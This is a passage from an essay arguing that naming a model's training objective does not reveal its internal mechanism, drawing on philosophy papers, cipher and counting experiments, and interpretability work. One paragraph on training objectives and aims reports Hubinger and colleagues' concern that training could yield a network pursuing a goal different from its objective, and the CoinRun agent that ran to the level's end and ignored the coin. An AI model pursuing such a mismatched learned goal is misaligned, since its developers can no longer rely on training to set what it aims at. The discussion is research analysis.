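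The name of the training rule doesn't distinguish these two systems, but a slightly longer description of their training does, because one learned from text about baseball and the other from text about baking. The example therefore more strongly suggests that the objective is only part of the training than that training can't explain what a model does.

Some facts about a model are harder to learn from its training. When Llama-3.1-8B gets a question about months wrong, the training data might show that such questions are rare, but researchers had to examine the model's internals to find that it had often done the addition correctly.

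### Superfluous or impossible

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments that use a model's history or workings to deny that it has a mind. The paper is by two university philosophers and two researchers at Google. They distinguish arguments that a capacity is superfluous, because the behaviour has another explanation, from arguments that it is impossible, because nothing with that history or those workings could have it. These are simplified versions of their examples:

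| Starting point | The capacity is superfluous | The capacity is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| How engineers trained the model | It reports experiences because its training text is full of such reports. | It can't understand language because it didn't learn by communicating with people. |
| How the model works now | It seems to assert things, but token prediction explains this without beliefs. | It can't feel pain because it multiplies matrices and has no body. |

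An argument that a capacity is superfluous works only if the explanations with and without that capacity compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and if the explanation without it is better.

The explanations are often compatible. A model may answer "42" both because training favoured correct continuations and because some of its units add numbers, just as a person may reach for a glass both because certain neurons fired and because they are thirsty. *Deflating Deflationism* points out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so training on prediction includes training on arithmetic.

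The paper accepts that the explanations plausibly compete when a model reports conscious experiences. Human text contains many descriptions of experience, and a model could produce similar ones by imitation alone. Imitation is a less complete explanation of correct sums that never appeared in the training text, because something in the model still has to compute the answer.

When explanations compete, people often prefer the one that names the training rule because it is simpler, but it may be simple because it is uninformative. Suppose a model is given a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. If the model correctly predicts that Sally will look in the basket, it may be tracking what each character believes, in which case it should also succeed on reworded versions. It may instead be matching a familiar story, in which case small changes should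 make it fail. The explanation "engineers trained it to predict the next token" is consistent with both possibilities.

Researchers who take what they call the teleological approach have used the training objective to predict particular kinds of error. The paper therefore goes too far when it suggests that explanations based on the objective account for everything after the fact and predict nothing. But these predictions of error don't generally identify the mechanism behind a model's success on a given task.

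Anyone arguing that a capacity is impossible needs even more support, because they have to show that it requires a certain history or a body. That requirement is usually in dispute for pain or understanding. For learned algorithms, the general version of this argument is wrong, because researchers found procedures inside the modular adders, which were trained only on questions and answers.

### Shanahan's own position

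Grzankowski, Downes and Forber treat Shanahan as a leading defender of the view that models are just next-token predictors. He did write that next-token prediction is what a language model does, as "an engineering fact". But in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects the reductionist reading and says he should have written that one can "cast" many tasks as next-token prediction, not "reduce" them to it. He is asking when words like "belief" are appropriate, and he doesn't want "really" or "just" read as metaphysical claims.

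Shanahan uses "language model" in the strict sense to mean a function that takes in tokens and returns probabilities. The function does nothing until engineers embed it in a larger program that samples words and takes turns with a user. So his engineering fact describes the form of the output, which almost any mechanism could produce.

Shanahan's main argument is that knowing which words are likely is different from knowing a fact. Even if a model "knows" that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", he calls it a category mistake to equate this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. As a test, he offers a nursery rhyme in which "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", although "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact.

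Shanahan thinks the word "belief" naturally applies to creatures that change what they say and do after finding something out. A person can go and see whether a pot is full of water, but a simple chatbot can't. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate as engineers give chatbots images, tools and eventually a body.

This argument is about the network's relation to the world, so it would still apply even if we fully understood the network's internal workings. It is stronger for geography than for arithmetic. A network that has learned to add gives true sums a higher probability than false ones, including sums it has never seen, and checking a sum doesn't require observing the world.

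Shanahan is much closer to his critics on reasoning. He notes that a logical inference is valid whatever its sentences are about, so a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection to saying that it reasons. "All squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle" implies that Gilfred is splonky, even though nobody knows what a squirgle is. He worries that a model may imitate the form of an argument without following the logic. He says that fully trusting a bare model's arguments would require reverse engineering it and finding a mechanism whose steps follow the logical ones.

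Shanahan also offers a thought experiment against describing a model by its training. Vast numbers of raters start with a model that produces random strings and reward anything slightly more meaningful, beginning with fragments such as "the cat". After an impossibly long time, the model would have abilities like those of a model trained to predict text. He concludes that what the finished model is like matters more than how it was produced.

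### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, avoid the redescription fallacy by giving a reason why a capacity should be impossible. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation that pairs an expression *e* with a communicative intent *i* that it can evoke, and understanding as getting from *e* to *i*. A system trained only to predict strings receives expressions but no intents, so they argue that it can't learn how the two are related.

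In their best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting one person's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that person's place.

The octopus can keep up with small talk. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without arousing suspicion. But it couldn't build the catapult, because it has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with any object. When a bear attacks the islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful advice.

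Bender and Koller limit the argument to systems trained only to predict strings. They accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning if its training data also included photographs or information about how texts relate to each other. Assistants trained on images and on scored answers therefore fall at least partly outside the argument.

It is hard to deny that strings of text never present an actual coconut. Bender and Koller's argument is less convincing as a prediction of behaviour. They say that people constantly have new things to communicate, so an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But memorising isn't the only alternative to meaning. Nanda and colleagues' network learned a general procedure for adding numbers that it received only as arbitrary symbols. Bender and Koller could accept this, since they say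 that accurate translation by machines trained only on text would show that translation doesn't require understanding. Their argument would then leave open what algorithms such a machine contains.

Bender and Koller also consider a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but with no data from running the programs. They argue that it would have no way to learn what a program outputs. Colleagues objected that such code includes unit tests, which specify the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller reply that a human developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret these tests.

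If a test in the training data contains "add(27, 15) == 42", the "42" is another token to predict, and a model lowers its loss by predicting it correctly. The model might do this by memorising tests or by learning what the code does, and neither requires labels showing which lines are tests.

### The comparison with evolution

Many defenders of language models compare training with evolution. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes several levels of optimisation, starting with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction and produced brains that learn. On his account, brains learn largely by predicting the next sensory input, and this produces a model of the world and procedures such as carrying the one in addition. In his comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction to learning from the senses.

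Alexander concludes that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" is the same mistake as calling humans "just survival-and-reproduction machines". Evolution shaped the human brain to promote reproduction, but nobody solves a maths problem by thinking about how to reproduce, and a monk can use that same brain to take a vow of celibacy.

The essay *Against LLM reductionism* brings evolution closer to language model training by imagining chimpanzees bred to predict the next word of texts from the internet. A hundred thousand of them live in sensory deprivation, and only the best 1 per cent reproduce, for a trillion years. Early useful mutations might only make the animals choose "the" and "a" more often. Later ones might lead them to complete "from time to" with "time", or to use grammar. The essay speculates that the accumulated rules might eventually be indistinguishable in function from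 knowledge and inference.

Both comparisons show that a process's selection criterion need not appear in what it selects. Breeding rewards correct predictions no matter how a chimpanzee arrives at them. One such case is enough to show that we can't, in general, infer the mechanism from the selection rule.

A base model is less like the monk than Alexander's comparison suggests. Pretraining scores each of the model's predictions, whereas evolution doesn't score individual thoughts. When a base model continues a text, it is doing the task it was trained on, whatever algorithm it uses, while the monk is not reproducing, which is what evolution selected for.

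Gradient descent also differs from mutation because it has a slope for every weight, while breeding shows only which chimpanzee did well, not which gene was responsible. The parity experiments show that this slope may be close to zero even when a solution exists. Biology is therefore a poor guide to which algorithms a network will find. The chimpanzee essay acknowledges that training and evolution differ and that it's unclear which differences matter. It also has to assume that chimpanzees can inherit something like knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is.

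Grzankowski and colleagues think a formal link between natural selection and learning makes the comparison more than superficial. Suppose two types of animal are equally common, but one leaves three times as many offspring. Its share of the population rises from 50 to 75, 90 and 96 per cent over three generations. A simple learner choosing between two responses shows the same percentages if it multiplies each response's weight by its success rate and one response succeeds three times as often as the other. But a language model doesn't store a separate weight for each response. It uses the same parameters for every prompt, and pretraining adjusts them along a gradient calculated from the correct token. The link fits reinforcement learning better, where successful answers become more common from round to round.

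Alexander's version also depends on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its sensory input. The theory is influential, but neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain it explains. Alexander calls sensory prediction a close but not exact analogue of next-token prediction. He also says that people don't feel as if they are predicting anything while they do maths, but this is weak evidence about how their brains work, because self-reports can be wrong, as when Claude said that it carried the one but hadn't.

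### "Could" is not "does"

If the same training rule can produce a lookup table or a carrying procedure, naming the rule doesn't show whether a network contains a table or carries digits. Alexander overlooks this when he writes that the inside of an AI probably looks like a world-model, "the same as yours". We know from other evidence that people reason about tigers and sums, but whether language models do is in dispute. The line-break mechanism is good evidence about line breaks, but it doesn't settle that broader question.

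The same training rule can produce different systems when the training data differ. Bai and colleagues' small transformer either failed at multiplication or mastered it, depending on its training examples, and Zhang and colleagues' image networks either generalised or memorised, depending on the labels.

Millière and Buckner start from the sceptical hypothesis that a language model is like Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up all its replies, and ask what evidence counts against it. They compare a model that has seen the test questions in training to a student who has found the answer key online, and whose perfect score is therefore poor evidence of understanding.

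Starting from the sceptical hypothesis is a sensible way to test a single ability, but it doesn't make the hypothesis likely. For long sums, a complete table isn't feasible. We should leave the question open for an ability that nobody has investigated.

Mistakes don't quickly settle the question either. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* describes models that gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. The models had evidently repeated a memorised answer, but people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Such an error shows that a general procedure, if there is one, didn't control the answer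 on that occasion.

Other failures come from the input. Language models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", partly because they may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. Such a failure is poor evidence about whether the model can count.

### Training objectives and aims

A system's loss doesn't determine what the system pursues either, if it pursues anything. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. This goal could differ from the training objective, as long as both favoured the same actions during training. They described this as a possibility and had no clear example from a real network. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a simpler case of the mismatch.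 They trained a network to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin at the far end of each level. When they moved the coin, the network often ignored it and ran to the end. The coin had always been at the end during training, so the reward couldn't determine whether the network learned to reach the coin or the end. The experiment doesn't show that the network was searching for ways to achieve a goal, because a habit of running to the right would produce much the same behaviour.

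## What the training rule does predict

A training rule can help predict where a system will make mistakes even if it doesn't determine the system's mechanism. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food. A biologist could have guessed this from how the two birds live, without examining their brains. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. Their "teleological approach", from the Greek word for a goal, predicts which tasks should be easy or hard for a system from the problem it developed to solve.

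For a language model, they define the problem by three things: the training task (predicting the next word), the training data (text from the internet) and the architecture (a neural network, which picks up the statistics of its data). From these they derived three predictions about problems where a fixed rule determines the answer:

- Models do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex.
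- Models do better when the right answer is probable text.
- Models sometimes do better when the question is probable text, but this effect is weaker.

McCoy and colleagues predict that some problems are harder than others for a language model, but they explicitly don't claim that any are impossible.

The first prediction needs little argument, since networks generally improve with practice. The second is more surprising, because the probability of a sentence shouldn't matter when a rule fixes the answer. The argument for it uses Bayes' rule, according to which the best output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

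P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how probable the output is as text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong output a fit of zero, so the second factor would make no difference. But a trained network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero.

Rot-13 is a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a network reads "bjy" and gives "owl" a fit of 0.99 and "own" a fit of 0.001. After the words "a bridge of their", "own" might have a probability of 0.1 and "owl" 0.00001. Multiplying fit by probability gives 0.0001 for "own" and 0.0000099 for "owl", so the wrong word scores about ten times higher even though the network read the letters almost perfectly. If the text were about birds and the probability of "owl" rose to 0.01, the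 right word would score 99 times higher.

GPT-4 made this mistake. When it deciphered the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it replaced "owl" with "own". In another sentence it turned "otters" into "others". McCoy and colleagues point out that a network need not calculate the two factors separately. The formula describes the problem, and they expect any system that solves it imperfectly to show the same bias.

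### Ciphers, reversed sentences and Pig Latin

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding ciphers, reversing lists of words, counting and sorting. To vary the probability of the answers, they took 100 sentences from a news site and replaced some words with unlikely ones. They then shuffled the words in these altered sentences to get the least probable set. One task used Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the consonants at the start of a word to its end and adds "ay".

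| What GPT-4 had to do | Accuracy, probable answers | Accuracy, improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |

How common a task is had just as large an effect. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. Tutorials on ciphers often use a shift of 1, or the shift of 3 that Julius Caesar used. GPT-4 correctly translated 42 per cent of sentences into a common form of Pig Latin and 23 per cent into a rare one, though the two forms differ only in the ending they add to words that start with a vowel.

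Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order in a large sample of internet text, and GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 per cent, so reversing an order isn't difficult in itself.

The probability of the input mattered much less, as predicted. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding sentences in rot-13 was 21 per cent for probable sentences and 11 per cent for improbable ones, and the researchers found no significant effect in three similar tasks. The large effect was in recalling birthdays, a task with no rule to apply. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99 per cent of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23 per cent of the least mentioned.

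These results support the three predictions, but not all of them depend on next-token prediction. Almost any system that learns from examples would do better on common tasks. People also find the alphabet harder to recite backwards, presumably because they rarely practise it. The preference for probable answers is more specific to a system that has learned the probabilities of text.

### Models trained to reason

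McCoy and colleagues left later training out of their analysis. OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the original tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. GPT-4 formed 76 per cent of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words but only 3 per cent from the second letters, whereas o1 scored 100 and 99.9 per cent. The gap may have shrunk partly because the tests were too easy for o1. On a harder sorting test, in which every word began with "i", o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens for rare ciphers and acronyms than for common ones, even where its accuracy was the same.

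o1's accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On the cipher, it ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable, a gap about as wide as GPT-4's.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that a teleological analysis must consider every kind of training a system has had. This is sensible, but it makes the approach harder to refute, because reinforcement learning can explain an effect that shrinks and pretraining can explain one that persists. Predicting which will happen would require knowing how the two kinds of training combine.

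Studies with other aims offer some evidence about later models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that its method for generating better instructions improved decoding most on uncommon shifts and also helped some of the weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its low setting. In Musawi and Lu's *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded every text made of real words at a shift of 3, but only 68 per cent at a shift of 9. For nonsense words, it decoded 28 per cent at a shift of 3 and 32 per cent at a shift of 9.

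The most recent evidence comes from counting. In earlier tests, GPT-4 counted more accurately when the answer was a common number such as 30 than when it was a rare one such as 29. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models, some of them released in 2026, to count identical items. The median model lost count at 50 items and the best at 627. Among models that could run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on did not change the median. Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, as one would expect if models favour common numbers.

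But another pattern doesn't fit this explanation. Past the point where it began to miscount, Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave an answer exactly 100 too low, with the last digit still correct. This looks more like a slip in a counting procedure than a guess at a common number. Dai and Fan didn't measure how probable the answers were, so we can't tell from their results how much of the old bias remains in current models. Finding out would take an experiment like the one with the ciphers, which kept the task the same and changed only the probability of the answer.

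### Correct letters, wrong word

The cipher also shows how a correct procedure and a preference for probable text can operate together. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode each word one letter at a time and write down each letter before giving the whole word. The correct answers ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". All had seven letters and two tokens, so differences in length or tokenization can't explain the results.

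The researchers could then compare the letters GPT-4 wrote with its final answer. If the letters were S, T, A and Z, for example, it might still answer "STAY". These are the results for a shift of 4, with 100 strings of each kind:

| Answer | All letters right, final word wrong | Some letters wrong, final word right |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | 7 of 26 | 34 of 74 |
| Nonsense | 14 of 21 | 1 of 79 |

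When the answer was nonsense, GPT-4 decoded all seven letters correctly in 21 cases but then gave a different final answer in 14 of them. So a model can shift letters correctly and still give the wrong answer because it tends to produce probable text. When the answer was a common word, the same tendency corrected nearly half of GPT-4's mistakes.

We would expect this preference from the training rule, but we can't work out from the rule how the model shifts letters. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25, which suggests that GPT-4 tended to move letters in whichever direction around the alphabet was shorter. With shifts of 20 to 23, some of its wrong letters were the ones it would have reached by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. There was also a peak in accuracy at 13, which is the longest shift when counted in the shorter direction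 but also the most common cipher, and this points to memorisation. Nobody could have derived this mixture of methods from the formula −ln *p*. The mixture is still an inference from behaviour, since the researchers didn't examine GPT-4's internal states.

Some of these mistakes need no special explanation. As *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) points out, small errors add up over many steps. A model that decodes each letter correctly 90 per cent of the time will get all seven letters right only 48 per cent of the time, regardless of how engineers trained it.

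The experiment also showed that GPT-4 could do the arithmetic that the cipher requires, since it was almost perfect when Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers. Decoding only 2 per cent of sentences with a shift of 2 is therefore not enough to show that a model cannot shift letters. The result also counts against McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4 might have memorised the rot-13 versions of particular words instead of learning the general rule. Musawi and Lu similarly found that GPT-4o could state the rule but often failed to apply it. When they asked for a table of which letter stands for which, every valid table it wrote was correct, but with a shift of 9 it got only 2 per cent of the texts right, counting encoding and decoding together.

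### A short recipe for a large network

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the architecture, the objective and the learning rule may be all that anyone can describe compactly about a network, because the trained network itself may have no short description. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights.

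Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe. Nobody has a comparable list for Go, and however many rules one writes down, the ones left out still matter. They think knowledge of the world is more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No principle generates such facts, so a network that has learned many of them has to store them somewhere.

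They also propose a test. A useful description of how a trained network works should let us write an equally good network without training.

Networks that do modular addition pass this test, because the rotation method fits on a page and a programmer could set the weights from it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that the complexity of such networks typically falls during training when they stop memorising and begin to generalise, as expected if a short method replaces a long list. But modular addition is closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go. The handmade curve detectors of Olah and colleagues are a more telling case, because they replaced part of a network trained on photographs, the kind of network Lillicrap and Kording had in mind.

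No one can write a whole language model this way, so their argument still holds for complete models. But some of the things a model does may still have short descriptions. A telephone directory can hold millions of unrelated entries, yet the method for finding a name in it takes only two sentences to explain. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to store the name of element 13, but researchers can explain in a few steps how it determines whether the word fits on the line.

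The short recipe is also incomplete. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that most of the information in the weights comes from the training data, which nobody can summarise. Someone who had all the data and reran the training exactly would only get another copy of the network, and would still have to find out whether it carries digits. Their advice is more convincing when applied to engineering, because knowing how to train a system usually helps more in altering or improving it than having a list of its weights. They also accept that researchers may one day understand such networks.

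### What is still in dispute

McCoy and colleagues recommend viewing a model that is doing mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". If this is a claim about the mechanism, it goes further than their experiments and comes close to the redescription fallacy. They showed that training on text leaves a bias even in answers that a fixed rule determines, and a model that adds by rotation could have that bias too. They present their approach as a source of hypotheses about how models work, to be combined with other methods.

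The bias rules out some mechanisms. If GPT-4 had run every cipher through an exact decoder and printed the result, it would have done as well on nonsense as on news. A table of memorised words would not explain the results either, because GPT-4 decoded some nonsense strings that it had probably not seen before. But many mechanisms remain consistent with the training rule. GPT-4 might shift letters and separately guess the word, with the two results competing to determine the output. It might have learned to shift some combinations of letters more reliably than others, or have memorised fragments of words and worked out the rest.

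The remaining disagreement is largely about how much the bias matters, which depends on the mechanism as well as the rule. In the owl example, the network wrongly answers "own" only while it scores that word's fit to the letters above about 0.0001. If further training makes its reading of the letters reliable enough to bring the score below that, it will answer "owl", even though it still assigns "own" 10,000 times more probability based on the rest of the sentence.
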